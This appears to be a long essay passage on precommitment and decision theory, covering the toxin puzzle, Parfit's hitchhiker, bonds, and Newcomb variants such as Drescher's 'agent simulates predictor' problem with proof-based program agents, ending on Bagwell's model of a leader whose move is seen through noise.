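In Kavka's story, Nora's son suggests something similar. She could sign an agreement to give everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she doesn't drink the toxin, or hire a hitman to kill her in that case. But her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Kavka needed this clause because such an incentive would give Nora an ordinary reason to drink, and then she would have no trouble intending to.

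Making both of Newcomb's boxes transparent helps show how large a bond must be and who would post one. The predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the player, after seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem, with the million in place of the rescue and the $1,000 in place of the fare. Some philosophers would still pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these philosophers are responding to how the stories are told, since cheating someone who saved your life feels worse than outwitting a predictor.

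Suppose the player can put $1,001 in escrow before looking at the boxes. A third party holds the money and returns it only if the player leaves the $1,000 behind. The table shows the player's overall gain or loss.

| | Player sees the million | Player sees no million |
|---|---|---|
| **No bond, leaves the $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **No bond, takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| **Bond, leaves the $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
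| **Bond, takes both boxes** | $999,999 | −$1 |

With the bond, the player is a dollar better off leaving the $1,000, whatever they see. The predictor can work this out, so it puts in the million.

But not every player would post the bond. A player who follows evidential decision theory chooses the action she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. If she also ignores what she will want later, she has no reason to post the bond. The best result she can imagine with it is leaving the $1,000 and getting the million, with her deposit returned, and she can imagine the same result without it. Even a small fee would make her decline.

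If she thinks ahead, she will realise that without the bond she would take both boxes once she saw them, since by then she would learn nothing new about their contents from her choice. The predictor would have foreseen this and left her only $1,000. With the bond, she would get the million, so she should post it. She would not take both boxes anyway and lose her deposit, because the deposit changes which choice she will prefer.

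Someone who follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects. He would post the bond before the predictor makes its forecast, because that would cause the million to be there. After the forecast he wouldn't, even if he hadn't yet looked in the box, because he could no longer affect the contents and the bond would only make him give up $1,000. A predictor that foresaw this would have left out the million.

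### Getting out of a bond

A bond also fails if the person holding it will release the agent. Suppose the hitchhiker has arranged for a friend in town to keep $1,001 of his money if he doesn't pay the driver. When he arrives, he can offer the friend $500 to cancel the arrangement. If the friend refuses, the hitchhiker will pay the driver and the friend will get nothing. So the friend accepts, and they split the $1,000 that should have gone to the driver. A driver who expects this will leave him in the desert. Schelling's house seller undid the buyer's bet in the same way, but here the person who posted the bond undoes it himself.

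The driver also has to know about the bond. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract between an employer and an agent can't commit the agent when the other players can't observe its terms, if everyone knows that the two have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract solves the usual incentive and risk problems between them. He added that these conditions typically don't hold, and that terms written to deal with those problems may then commit the agent as a side effect. Katz considered renegotiation only briefly.

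In *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) find that a contract with an outsider has no strategic effect if the parties can renegotiate it without difficulty. The contract could have an effect only by making a player act against her own interests at some point in the game. If the game reached that point, she and the outsider could both gain by changing the contract.

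Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe a bond that survives. One player makes a low or a high offer, worth 1 or 3 to a second player if she accepts. She gets nothing if she rejects the low offer, so she would accept it, and the first player makes it. She would like to commit to rejecting it. Suppose she contracts to pay an outsider 0.5 if she accepts an offer and to receive 0.5 from him if she rejects one. She now gets 0.5 whether she accepts or rejects a low offer, so she is willing to reject it, and the first player makes the high offer instead.

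If the outsider saw her receive a low offer, he would gladly change the contract, because her rejection would cost him 0.5. But he can't see the offer. When she asks for new terms, he thinks she has received the high offer and is trying to avoid paying him, so he refuses and the contract stays in force. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe another game in which the commitment fails even though the outsider can't see the first player's move.

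The hitchhiker's bond is harder to protect than the contract in the bargaining game. That contract supports a threat, and when the threat works, the player never needs to be released from the contract. The hitchhiker has to keep a promise, so he has a reason to seek release every time he reaches town. He needs a bondholder who won't bargain with him, and the driver needs to know that the bondholder won't bargain before she lets him into the car. Nora's son saw this problem when he suggested that she make a promise to someone who would not release her from it.

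### Judging the whole plan

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational agent could keep such promises without a bond. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier observed that people who always maximise their own utility can end up with less of it, because others won't make agreements with them. He proposed that they instead accept constrained maximisation, a principle of keeping mutually beneficial agreements in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

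In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) developed a test for when to act on an intention. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier held that rational choice aims at making one's life go as well as possible, but that a person needn't judge each act directly by that aim. She should deliberate in whatever way makes her life go best, but she should not act on an intention if she expects doing so to leave her worse off than if she had never formed it.

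By this test, the hitchhiker should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. Nora should drink, because a million dollars and a day of pain is better than neither. If the Countess defies the Baron, he shouldn't carry out his threat to expose her, because he would lose 100, whereas he would have lost nothing if he had never threatened her.

Levy reports two answers from Gauthier to the suggestion that Nora could intend to drink, collect the money and then change her mind. First, if she thinks of this before midnight, she may be unable to form the intention. Second, although she might in fact change her mind later, she can't coherently plan to, because if she plans to abandon the intention, she never had it. She can therefore plan only to form the intention and drink, or to do neither.

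Levy agrees with Gauthier about which plan is better but denies that this makes drinking the toxin rational. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan. By the same standard, Nora should compare the outcomes of drinking and not drinking, and not drinking is better. A rational plan can therefore contain an irrational act. Levy adds that even if Nora would benefit from believing Gauthier's principle, that wouldn't show the principle to be true. Parfit (2001) similarly argues that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition but irrational to act on it. For example, a man facing an armed robber might sensibly take a drug that makes him too crazy to respond to threats, and then do foolish things under its influence.

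I think Levy and Parfit have the stronger argument about rationality, but the driver doesn't need to settle the dispute. She wants to know whether the hitchhiker will pay, and would take him even if paying were irrational. The dispute affects her only if he acts strictly on what he believes to be rational, because then whether he pays depends on whether he accepts Gauthier's view.

### Resolve and stable intentions

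Edward McClennen, whose 1990 book on sequential choice Gauthier called groundbreaking, defended resolute choice. A myopic agent ignores what it will want later, like the evidential player who saw no point in the bond. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them, so it looks for a bond if it expects to renege. A resolute agent chooses the best plan and then carries it out because it chose that plan, so a resolute hitchhiker pays after reaching town.

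The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that an agent controls only its present choice. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he discusses Newcomb Insurance. The visible box is empty, and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the player would take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the player must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

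| Plan | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one, bet on "right"** | $125 | −$75 |
| **Take one, bet on "wrong"** | $75 | $75 |
| **Take both, bet on "right"** | $25 | $25 |
| **Take both, bet on "wrong"** | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast was, the last plan pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. So a causal decision theorist choosing a whole plan in advance would never choose one that bets on "right". But when the time comes to bet, she is almost certain the forecast was right, so she bets on "right", even though she has learned nothing new and wants the same things as before.

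Schwarz thinks an agent should treat its own future acts like those of another person, so he doesn't see this mismatch as a failure of rationality. On this view, the hitchhiker may wish in the desert that he would pay later, but wishing doesn't let him control what he does in town.

Resolve doesn't always help in this example either. An agent resolved to take both boxes and bet on "wrong" would almost always lose $25, because the predictor would foresee her taking both. She would do better to take one box and bet on "right", for $125. A resolute agent therefore benefits only if she chooses her plan with the forecast in mind. Schwarz is right that an ordinary decision in the desert can't control a later one. But some people carry out their plans without reconsidering them, and a driver who can recognise such people can rely on them to do so.

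Michael Bratman's work on intention explains why people might be like this. Planning would be useless if we reconsidered every plan whenever we had the chance, so intentions need some stability. But this stability does little to stop the hitchhiker from keeping his $1,000, because he hardly needs to reconsider a complicated plan to see that refusing to pay would save him money. Levy reads Bratman as sympathetic to Kavka's argument, so Bratman apparently didn't think that the stability of intentions gets Nora her million.

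### Choosing a policy

An updateless hitchhiker pays in town, because paying was the better policy to choose before he knew whether the driver would take him.

Functional decision theory gives the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and to choose the output with the best results across everything that depends on that function. The driver's forecast depends on it because she has a model of how the hitchhiker decides. When he imagines refusing to pay in town, he must therefore also imagine her foreseeing it and leaving him behind, so he pays even though he is already safe. They argue that if it would be rational to bind yourself to an action, it should also be rational to act predictably as if you had. Acting this way saves the cost of a bond and works even when you had no warning in time to post one.

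In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds this advice "insane" in some cases. Suppose a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows he will never face a similar choice again. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. Likewise, the hitchhiker in town can no longer choose to be left in the desert. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

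Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional agents do better. If we compare two hitchhikers who are both already in town, the one who refuses to pay is $1,000 richer. The payer comes out ahead only if we also count how often each one reaches town. He accepts that counting this can be sensible, but says the result depends on the environment.

In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, so it recommends that he have them. This seems to me a more serious problem than the blackmail case. The driver is trying to predict what the hitchhiker will do, and he benefits if she expects him to pay. But the father wasn't predicting his son's choice, and the son would still have to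 accept a miserable life because he follows the same theory as his father.

Another difficulty is that a function has only one output for a given input, so an agent considering a different output must suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they have no satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, but point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about statements that may turn out to be contradictory. Schwarz replies that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, including that the box contains a round square.

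### Caring about the promise

Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. He would build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people. If the hitchhiker would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame about cheating the driver, he is better off paying, so his decision theory doesn't need to change. The shame works like a bond that he can't bribe a friend to release him from.

Nora would find this harder, because she has no obligation to the billionaire to drink the toxin and nobody suffers if she doesn't. She might promise herself that she will drink it, but Levy argues that such a promise creates at most a practical obligation, which the pain of drinking outweighs. The promise also has a more extreme form of the weakness in the hitchhiker's bond, because Nora can release herself from it and wants to. Kavka accepted that it could work for the rare person who takes pride in never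 breaking a promise to herself.

### Binding oneself in advance

Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 2011 that we should bind ourselves to taking one box in Newcomb's problem before we have any reason to think we will face it. Schwarz discusses the idea in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, where binding means turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision. He accepts that a rational agent who knows about the problem before the forecast would bind itself if it could, but he insists that it would then take one box without deciding to. On this description, a bound hitchhiker has no decision left to make in town, and nobody would object to treating him as fixed.

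Schwarz doubts that binding yourself in advance to take one box is generally worthwhile. In his case "Newcomb's Revenge", a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it thinks the player would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem, but players bound to take one box in the original leave with $1,000, while those who would have taken both leave with $1,001,000. Assuming the predictors never make mistakes, binding yourself is worthwhile only if the original problem makes up more than about 50.03 per cent of the cases you will face.

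Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes people for how they decide rather than for what they are predicted to do. Schwarz thinks his case is as fair as the original, because each predictor rewards a disposition. One reader replied that people often offer trust to those they expect to honour it, and rarely reward those they expect to betray it. I find this convincing for the hitchhiker, because a driver who rescued only people who broke their promise to pay would soon stop. A commenter also questioned how many everyday cases resemble Newcomb's problem, because people also care about their integrity and reputation.

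### When a promise holds without a bond

For the hitchhiker's promise to hold without a bond, he must choose to pay once he is in town, even though nobody would stop him from keeping the $1,000. The driver doesn't care whether the hitchhiker pays out of loyalty to a plan or because he would be ashamed not to. But whatever leads him to pay must last through the journey, despite any clever arguments for refusing that he thinks of on the way. If he knows himself well, he can honestly promise to pay only if he expects it to last.

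These conditions make the promise reliable, but they help him get the ride only if the driver can tell that he meets them. If she can only guess, she will pick up cheats as often as honest passengers. His honesty then makes her no more likely to stop, and it costs him $1,000 whenever she does.

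## A weak predictor facing a more powerful agent

The driver in the desert had only the hitchhiker's face to judge by. When the agent is a computer program, a predictor can read its code, but still has to work out what the code will do. In April 2010, the AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor can do very little computation and the agent can do a great deal.

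Drescher's predictor can't run the agent's program. It knows only in general terms how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent is updateless and can run the predictor's entire program, but it leaves with $1,000. A program far too simple to understand the problem can leave with $1,000,000.

### How the stronger agent loses the million

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, turned Drescher's problem into one about proofs in 2011. A proof here is a chain of steps from fixed axioms that a program can check mechanically, so a program can go through all possible proofs in order of length. The predictor goes through proofs up to a length N. If it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, it puts the million in the closed box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. (Slepnev's first description didn't cover the case where the predictor finds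 no proof at all. He later guessed that the box should then stay empty.)

The agent searches much further than the predictor. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this much", then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor has one axiom that the agent lacks, which is that the agent's proof system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite).

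1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor's whole search, so it finds out how much is in the closed box. Call this amount X.
2. It proves that taking one box pays X and that taking both pays X + $1,000.
3. It would therefore take one box only if it also found a proof that one box pays more than X + $1,000.
4. Suppose it found such a proof and did take one box. It would then have proved two different payoffs for something it really did, so its proof system would be inconsistent.
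5. The predictor's extra axiom rules this out. The predictor can therefore prove that the agent takes both boxes, without running the agent and without knowing X in advance.
6. The predictor leaves the closed box empty. The agent, having foreseen this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The agent and the predictor are right about each other. But if we replace the agent with a program whose only instruction is "take one box", the predictor finds its proof almost immediately and fills the box.

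In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an updateless agent gets the million because it treats the forecast as depending on its policy. Here, simulating the predictor prevents this. Once the agent has calculated X, it uses the same value for both actions because, as Drescher pointed out, something with a probability of 1 keeps that probability whatever else you suppose. Updatelessness usually concerns what an agent observes, but this agent learns the contents of the box by calculation and has no instruction to ignore the result.

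The strength of an agent's axioms matters as well as its computing time. Suppose the predictor has the unlimited search and the agent has the limited one, but the agent has stronger axioms, from which it can prove that the predictor's proofs are always correct. If the agent takes one box, the predictor can prove it by following the agent's finite search to the end. Because the predictor's proofs are correct, it can prove this only if the agent does take one box. The agent can work out both facts, so it can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and it takes one box. If we swap the two proof systems and search limits, the agent gets $1,000 again.

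### Every program without inputs is a constant

If a program takes no inputs, its code completely determines its output, whether it deliberates for a year or consists of a single instruction. Vladimir Nesov, who argued in the discussion of the blackmailing Baron that nobody can really commit first, makes this point in *Controlling Constant Programs*. It is a reason to call both the one-line program and the stronger agent constants, even though the stronger agent still has a choice to make.

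Nesov writes Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent's code twice, once to fill the box and once to make the choice, and then returns the payoff. If we replace each call with the agent's code, we get one long program with no inputs and nothing we could identify as the control variable.

This raises the puzzle of how to evaluate an action that a deterministic program will never take. Soares and Fallenstein say in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of such reasoning. Nesov answers that the agent usually can't work out its own decision beforehand, but can make a statement about that decision true or false by deciding. So it proves that taking one box would pay $1,000,000 and taking both would pay $1,000, and acts on the comparison. One of those conditionals is about an action the agent never takes, but it can't tell which one while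 it is deciding.

If all such programs are constants, being constant can't explain why one gets the million and another doesn't. The programs differ in how much work it takes to find the constant, and a reasonable measure of this is the length of the shortest proof of the program's output. A predictor that searches proofs up to length N can treat a program as known if that proof is no longer than N, so a program may be known to one predictor but not to another.

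Any program that finishes has at least one such proof, a list of every step of its run. For a slow program this list is hopelessly long, but there may be a shorter proof. If a program computes a billion digits of pi, throws them away and takes one box, the predictor needs to show only that the calculation ends and that the last instruction doesn't depend on the digits. There is no obvious shorter proof for the earlier car that steers by an uncomputed digit of pi, because its last instruction does depend on the digit.

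The stronger agent is fairly predictable by this measure, because the six steps above amount to a short proof that it takes both boxes. An agent that is easy to predict gets the million only if it predictably takes one box.

### Deciding before the simulation

One proposal is that the agent should decide early. Before simulating the predictor, it might reason that if it takes one box now, the predictor can prove this and will fill the box, but if it keeps thinking, it can get at most $1,000. It then takes one box and stops. Its whole run is short, so the predictor can follow it almost as easily as the one-line program.

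The agent has to stop thinking while the predictor can still predict it, but it also has to have thought for long enough to see that stopping is to its advantage. There may be no moment when both are true.

A simpler predictor runs the agent for N steps and leaves the box empty if the agent hasn't finished. If N is a random number about 100 binary digits long, any proof about this predictor has to include N, so the proof is at least about 100 digits long. An agent that tries every shorter string of digits first must check roughly 2 to the power of 100 strings, which is about N, so it runs out of time before it finds a proof that taking one box earns more. If N is enormous but has a short description, such as a tower of powers, the agent can find the proof in far fewer than N steps.

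The one-line program avoids all this because its programmer has already done the thinking, whereas an agent that decides early has to work out quickly, and for itself, that it should decide early.

### The branch that reneges

The objection to treating committed agents as fixed becomes concrete when the agent is a program. Suppose the code records an early decision to take one box and then keeps running. If later code can still choose both boxes, the predictor has to show that that code never runs. The table compares four ways the program could continue, assuming N is large enough for the predictor to find any proof described in the middle column.

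| After deciding on one box, the program | To fill the box, the predictor must prove that | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| stops and takes one box | the recorded decision is what the program does | $1,000,000 |
| simulates the predictor, then takes one box anyway | the simulation ends and doesn't affect the choice | $1,000,000 |
| simulates the predictor, then takes whatever pays more | the comparison never favours both boxes | $1,000 |
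| does the same, but forfeits $1,001 for taking both | the forfeit always outweighs the gain | $1,000,000 |

The objection is right about the third program. Taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, so the branch that reverses the early decision always runs. The early decision has no effect on the final choice, however strongly it is worded.

The fourth program has the same branch and still gets the million. Like the $1,001 bond, the forfeit makes taking both boxes a dollar worse whatever X is, so the predictor can prove in a couple of lines that the branch never runs. A program can therefore keep a decision variable and still be effectively fixed, provided that someone can easily prove how it will decide. A bond makes this possible by letting the predictor work out the decision by subtraction, without having to work out what is in the box.

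A program can lose money because of a branch that never runs. Suppose it takes one box unless it finds an even number above 2, below some gigantic limit, that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but they haven't proved it, and the predictor can't check that far either, so it leaves the box empty. If the mathematicians are right, the program completes its search, takes one box, and gets nothing. A program that was plainly going to take both boxes would have got $1,000.

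### Acting against a proof about oneself

Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) takes a less direct approach, in which the agent controls what it can learn about the forecast. The method comes from a classic argument about programs. Suppose a universal predictor could tell whether any given program will ever stop. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no universal predictor can exist. Nesov calls the part that does the opposite a diagonal step.

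An agent can use a diagonal step against its own proofs. It runs its proof system for K steps, and if it finds a proof that it will take some action, it takes a different one. Suppose the system proves only true statements. If it proved within K steps that the agent takes both boxes, the agent would take only one, and the proved statement would be false. So the system finds no such proof in those steps, and the agent never has to contradict one.

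The diagonal step is meant to stop agents from reasoning themselves into a bad choice, which can happen because anything follows from a false statement. If an agent in fact takes both boxes, then the statement "if it takes one box, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, because it does not take one box. Suppose the agent first found a proof of this statement, together with the correct proof that taking both boxes pays $1,000. It would then take both boxes, which would make the misleading statement true.

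Nesov worked out what length of proof the protection has to cover. Let L be the length of the ordinary proofs about what each action pays. If the agent also found a misleading proof of about that length, it could combine the two and prove, in slightly more than 2L, that it never takes one box. That proof would trigger the diagonal step, which can't happen in a system that proves only truths. So it is enough to cover proofs up to slightly more than 2L. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that K is part of the agent's code, so raising K could make proofs about the agent longer and raise L too. Nesov agreed this was possible and said L would have to be a bound that still holds after K is raised.

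For Drescher's problem, Nesov suggested applying the diagonal step to the predictor. If the agent proves within K steps that the predictor has forecast one box, it takes both. The predictor forecasts one box only when it has proved that the agent takes one. If its proofs are sound, the agent can't discover the forecast within K steps, because it would then take both boxes and falsify the predictor's proof. The agent therefore doesn't know what is in the box, and it can still try to prove that if it takes one box, the box is full. Nesov thought that this might also make the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to understand.

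Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't forecast two boxes, since the agent had a rule for taking both. Nesov replied that the aim was to prevent the agent from foreseeing a one-box forecast without ruling that forecast out. The agent should be unable to prove outright that the predictor forecasts one box, but able to prove it by assuming that the agent itself takes one box.

The researcher Wei Dai wasn't satisfied, and reported that Slepnev wasn't either. If the predictor does forecast one box, writing out its run proves this, and the proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that searches all proofs up to a greater length must find it. Dai couldn't see how the diagonal step would prevent that, except by causing the predictor to forecast something else.

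Nesov answered that the agent finds the conditional proof early, decides, and stops before it has done enough steps to simulate the predictor. K is tiny compared with what the agent could do if it kept going. This meets Dai's objection, but the method can work only if the agent decides early, leaving most of its power unused, and the conditional proof is short enough to find in that short time.

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose decisions it should avoid foreseeing. Nesov replied that he hadn't proposed a complete decision procedure. He suggested that an agent should perhaps treat all sorts of facts this way, since having control over something seems to mean that the agent can't foresee it outright but can foresee it given its own choice. He listed this as an open problem. He also left open the main claim, that the agent takes one box and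 the weak predictor foresees it, so the diagonal step is promising but not proven to work here.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) splits the agent's thinking into two stages. In the first, the agent thinks briefly and chooses a policy. In the second, it thinks for much longer and uses the results as the policy specifies.

Demski's agents use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which simple trading programs bet on which statements will turn out true. After a short run, the market might give a 60 per cent probability to a statement that a longer run would settle. An agent that chooses its policy at this point doesn't yet know what the predictor will forecast, so it can still see that the forecast varies with the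 policy.

The predictor also runs a logical inductor. It has less time than the agent has in total, but enough to simulate the agent's first stage and see which policy the agent chose. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take one box, the agent does best by taking one box just over 95 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent, the agent averages $1,000,040. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point of doubt costs the agent $10,000 and gains it only $10, so the agent does best by taking one box every time. The agent may later work out what is in the box, but its policy gives it no reason to use that information.

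Demski, who calls the method a "dirty trick", claims only that it works in the long run, over a series of ever larger versions of the problem in which the predictor's estimates become reliable. Whether the method works depends on how long the first stage lasts, and he offers no principled way to choose that length. If the stage is too short, the agent chooses its policy using nearly random beliefs. If it is too long, the agent already knows the forecast and faces Drescher's difficulty again.

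His earlier sketch, *Predictable Exploration*, considers adding more stages, so that the agent first decides how to decide, and so on. But some stage has to come first, and we have to ask how little thought we would trust to make that choice. A commenter on the later post proposed the same kind of extension, in which an even shorter run decides how to use the short one, but this leaves the same problem at the earlier stage.

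In some cases, no length for the first stage works. In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up if and only if the agent crosses as an experiment, to find out what happens. Demski sketches an argument that the agent will eventually find a proof that crossing is a bad idea and will refuse to cross from then on, even if it started with sensible beliefs. A shorter first stage delays this but doesn't prevent it, as long as the stage keeps growing with the size of the problem.

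Demski's explanation of why the trick works bears on the disagreement about decision variables. Someone outside Newcomb's problem can swap one agent for another and see the contents of the box change. An agent inside the problem can't do this, because it is already one particular agent and the box already holds one particular amount. Going back to a stage when it knew less gives the agent something like the outsider's view, in which different choices lead to different amounts. Demski adds that each stage gives a somewhat different view, and that none stands out as the correct one.

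### Learning not to look

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy would let the agent learn from experience. She notes that if the ordinary Newcomb problem repeats, almost any reasonable trial-and-error learner ends up taking one box, because it earns much more in the rounds when it does.

For Drescher's problem, she imagines an agent that can choose in each round whether to run demanding computations. The predictor sees the agent's state at the start of the round and tries to simulate it. This works unless the agent runs a computation too demanding for the predictor to follow. In that case the predictor may go wrong, and we can suppose it leaves the box empty by default. The agent can learn that the box is full when it avoids demanding computations and takes one box. It then stops simulating the predictor, although it still could.

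The part of the agent that makes this decision must be simple enough for the predictor to follow. Kosoy thinks some such requirement is unavoidable, because a predictor that understands too little about an agent hardly counts as predicting it.

Demski asked what happens when the agent values the future less than the present. If the predictor just expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking both boxes gains $1,000 today but loses $1,000,000 from tomorrow's box, so it is worthwhile only if the agent values a dollar tomorrow at less than a tenth of a cent today. In the final round, however, the agent has no later box to lose by taking both. A predictor that anticipated this would leave the last box empty, and the agent might then have no reason to take only one box in the round before, or the one before that.

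Kosoy replied that an agent that cares almost entirely about today is right to take both boxes, given what it wants. Demski objected that if the predictor and agent both get time to think before the first round, the predictor may be right from the start, and an agent that would take one box does better even in that round. Kosoy asked how the agent would learn that the predictor gets the first round right. It might learn this by meeting many predictors one after another, but then it would again have a series to learn from. Her approach looks convincing for an agent with plenty of practice, but it helps much less if the agent meets only one predictor and has had no practice beforehand.

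### Writing down nine

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor gains nothing when the agent loses the million. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, in which the weaker player gains what the stronger one loses. A woman, here called Mara, plays against an updateless program that can simulate her perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. If the total is higher, neither gets anything.

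Mara doesn't know in detail how the program works, but she knows that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the program will foresee it and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. So she writes 9, the program writes 1, and she gets nine times as much as an opponent that knows everything about her. (If she wrote 10, the program would get nothing whatever it did, and would have no reason to leave her the money.)

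Soares and Fallenstein compare Mara's advantage to moving first. The Baron had a similar advantage over the Countess, but he got it by modelling her in detail. Mara needs only one general fact about her opponent, and she doesn't have to be sure of it. Suppose that if she writes 9, the program writes 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, and that if she writes 5, it always writes 5. Writing 9 earns her $9p on average and writing 5 earns her $5, so 9 is better whenever p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

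*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shrinks the game to numbers from 0 to 3, and its commenters disagree about whether Mara has committed to anything. One said that she had only made a move. Another answered that being predictable had the effect of a commitment here, because it ruled out, in the program's calculations, her writing a lower number. This seems right about the result, but it blurs a useful distinction between being predictable and being committed. Mara could change her mind until her pen touches the paper, and her choice is fixed for the program only because it would predict that change too.

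A third commenter observed that a rock resting on the accelerator wins at Chicken against any intelligent driver. Another objected that a rock can't win because it has no preferences, but the driver who swerves loses just as much whether or not the rock can win. The commenter who gave the rock example added that people who try to make themselves stupid to gain the same advantage face all the usual problems of precommitment.

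The program could protect itself with a policy, much as the Countess did. It could write 5 whatever it foresees, and if Mara knows this, she does best to write 5 too. If she is wrong about the program and writes 9 anyway, both get nothing. Or it could respond to a 9 with a 1 only 55 per cent of the time. Mara would then average $4.95 from writing 9, slightly less than she would get from writing 5. Although the program can predict Mara completely, either policy works only if she knows about it, and she knows only that her opponent is clever.

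### Is the problem fair to the stronger agent?

Drescher's problem looks unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's test, because the agent's payoff depends on its reasoning as well as its choice. Two programs may both take one box, but the predictor will fill the box only for the one it can understand.

A problem can make any way of thinking look bad by punishing it. A problem that paid a million dollars to agents that chose whichever option came first in the alphabet would defeat every agent that cared about its payoff, but nobody would conclude that agents should choose alphabetically. A commenter on Drescher's problem compared it to this one, but found Drescher's more reasonable. An actual predictor has limited time, and will often withhold trust when it can't tell what an agent will do. The agent can use any method that the predictor can follow and that leads to taking one box.

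The extra axiom is harder to defend. The predictor assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent, but the agent can't assume the same about the predictor's. If each had an axiom saying that the other's system was consistent, both systems would become inconsistent. Some people conclude that in Slepnev's version the agent is right to take both boxes, because it has no grounds for trusting the predictor's proofs. Kosoy has a related doubt about the scenario itself, and finds it odd to assume that the weak predictor will be right when an agent with far more computing power can find out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski replies that such an agent could do this but would gain nothing by it.

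The problem is probably an unfair test of whether an agent chooses well, since the stronger agent fails partly because of an assumption that only the predictor can make. It still seems a fair illustration of what an agent can lose by being hard to predict, because the stronger player also does badly in Mara's game, which needs no special axioms.

### The price of deciding early

Every proposed solution has the agent decide something before it has finished thinking. This is a good trade in Newcomb's problem, where the agent gives up a chance at $1,000 to get $1,000,000, but only if the agent is right about which problem it faces.

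Suppose an agent decides early to take one box whenever it sees two boxes of this kind. In a fraction q of cases, a weak predictor has set up the boxes, and the early decision earns $1,000,000 where the stronger agent would have got $1,000. In the other cases, someone tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the closed box, and the early decision loses $1,000. Deciding early earns more on average if q is above 0.1 per cent. If the closed box could hold only $2,000, q would have to be above 50 per cent. In general, q has to exceed the amount in the open box divided by the most the closed box can hold.

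An agent that first finds out which case it is in avoids the waste, but only if the predictor can follow the investigation. Checking whether there is a predictor at all may take a few lines, which add little to the proof, but if the agent checks the predictor's entire calculation, the predictor can no longer follow. The agent can also write a rule that covers several cases, such as taking one box if the closed box could hold more than the open one, and both if it couldn't. Each further condition saves money in some case but lengthens the proof that the predictor has to find. If the agent knew N, it could add conditions until the proof was just short enough. Otherwise it has to guess how long it can think, and it loses the million if it thinks for slightly too long.

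## A first mover whose move is seen imperfectly

Ben swerved because he saw Anna's steering wheel leave the car and trusted what he saw. Economic models of a leader and a follower usually assume that the follower sees the leader's move just as clearly. Kyle Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped this assumption and found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

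In Bagwell's example, each player picks S or C, named after the economists Stackelberg and Cournot, who modelled competition between two firms. Cournot's firms choose their output at the same time, whereas one of Stackelberg's firms chooses first. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) uses the payoffs below for Bagwell's game, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower picks S | Follower picks C |
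|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader picks C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from C than from S, whatever the follower does. So if both choose at the same time, he picks C, she does best to pick C as well, and each gets 4. If he moves first and she sees his move, she does best to copy it. He would then get 5 from S and 4 from C, so he picks S and gains 1 compared with choosing at the same time.

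### How certainty removes the advantage

Suppose the leader still moves first and can't take his move back, but the follower gets only a report of it, which is wrong one time in a hundred. Suppose too that she is certain he picks S. She then picks S whatever the report, because she takes any report of C to be a mistake. That means the leader can pick C and get 6 instead of 5, so there is no equilibrium in which he picks S for certain.

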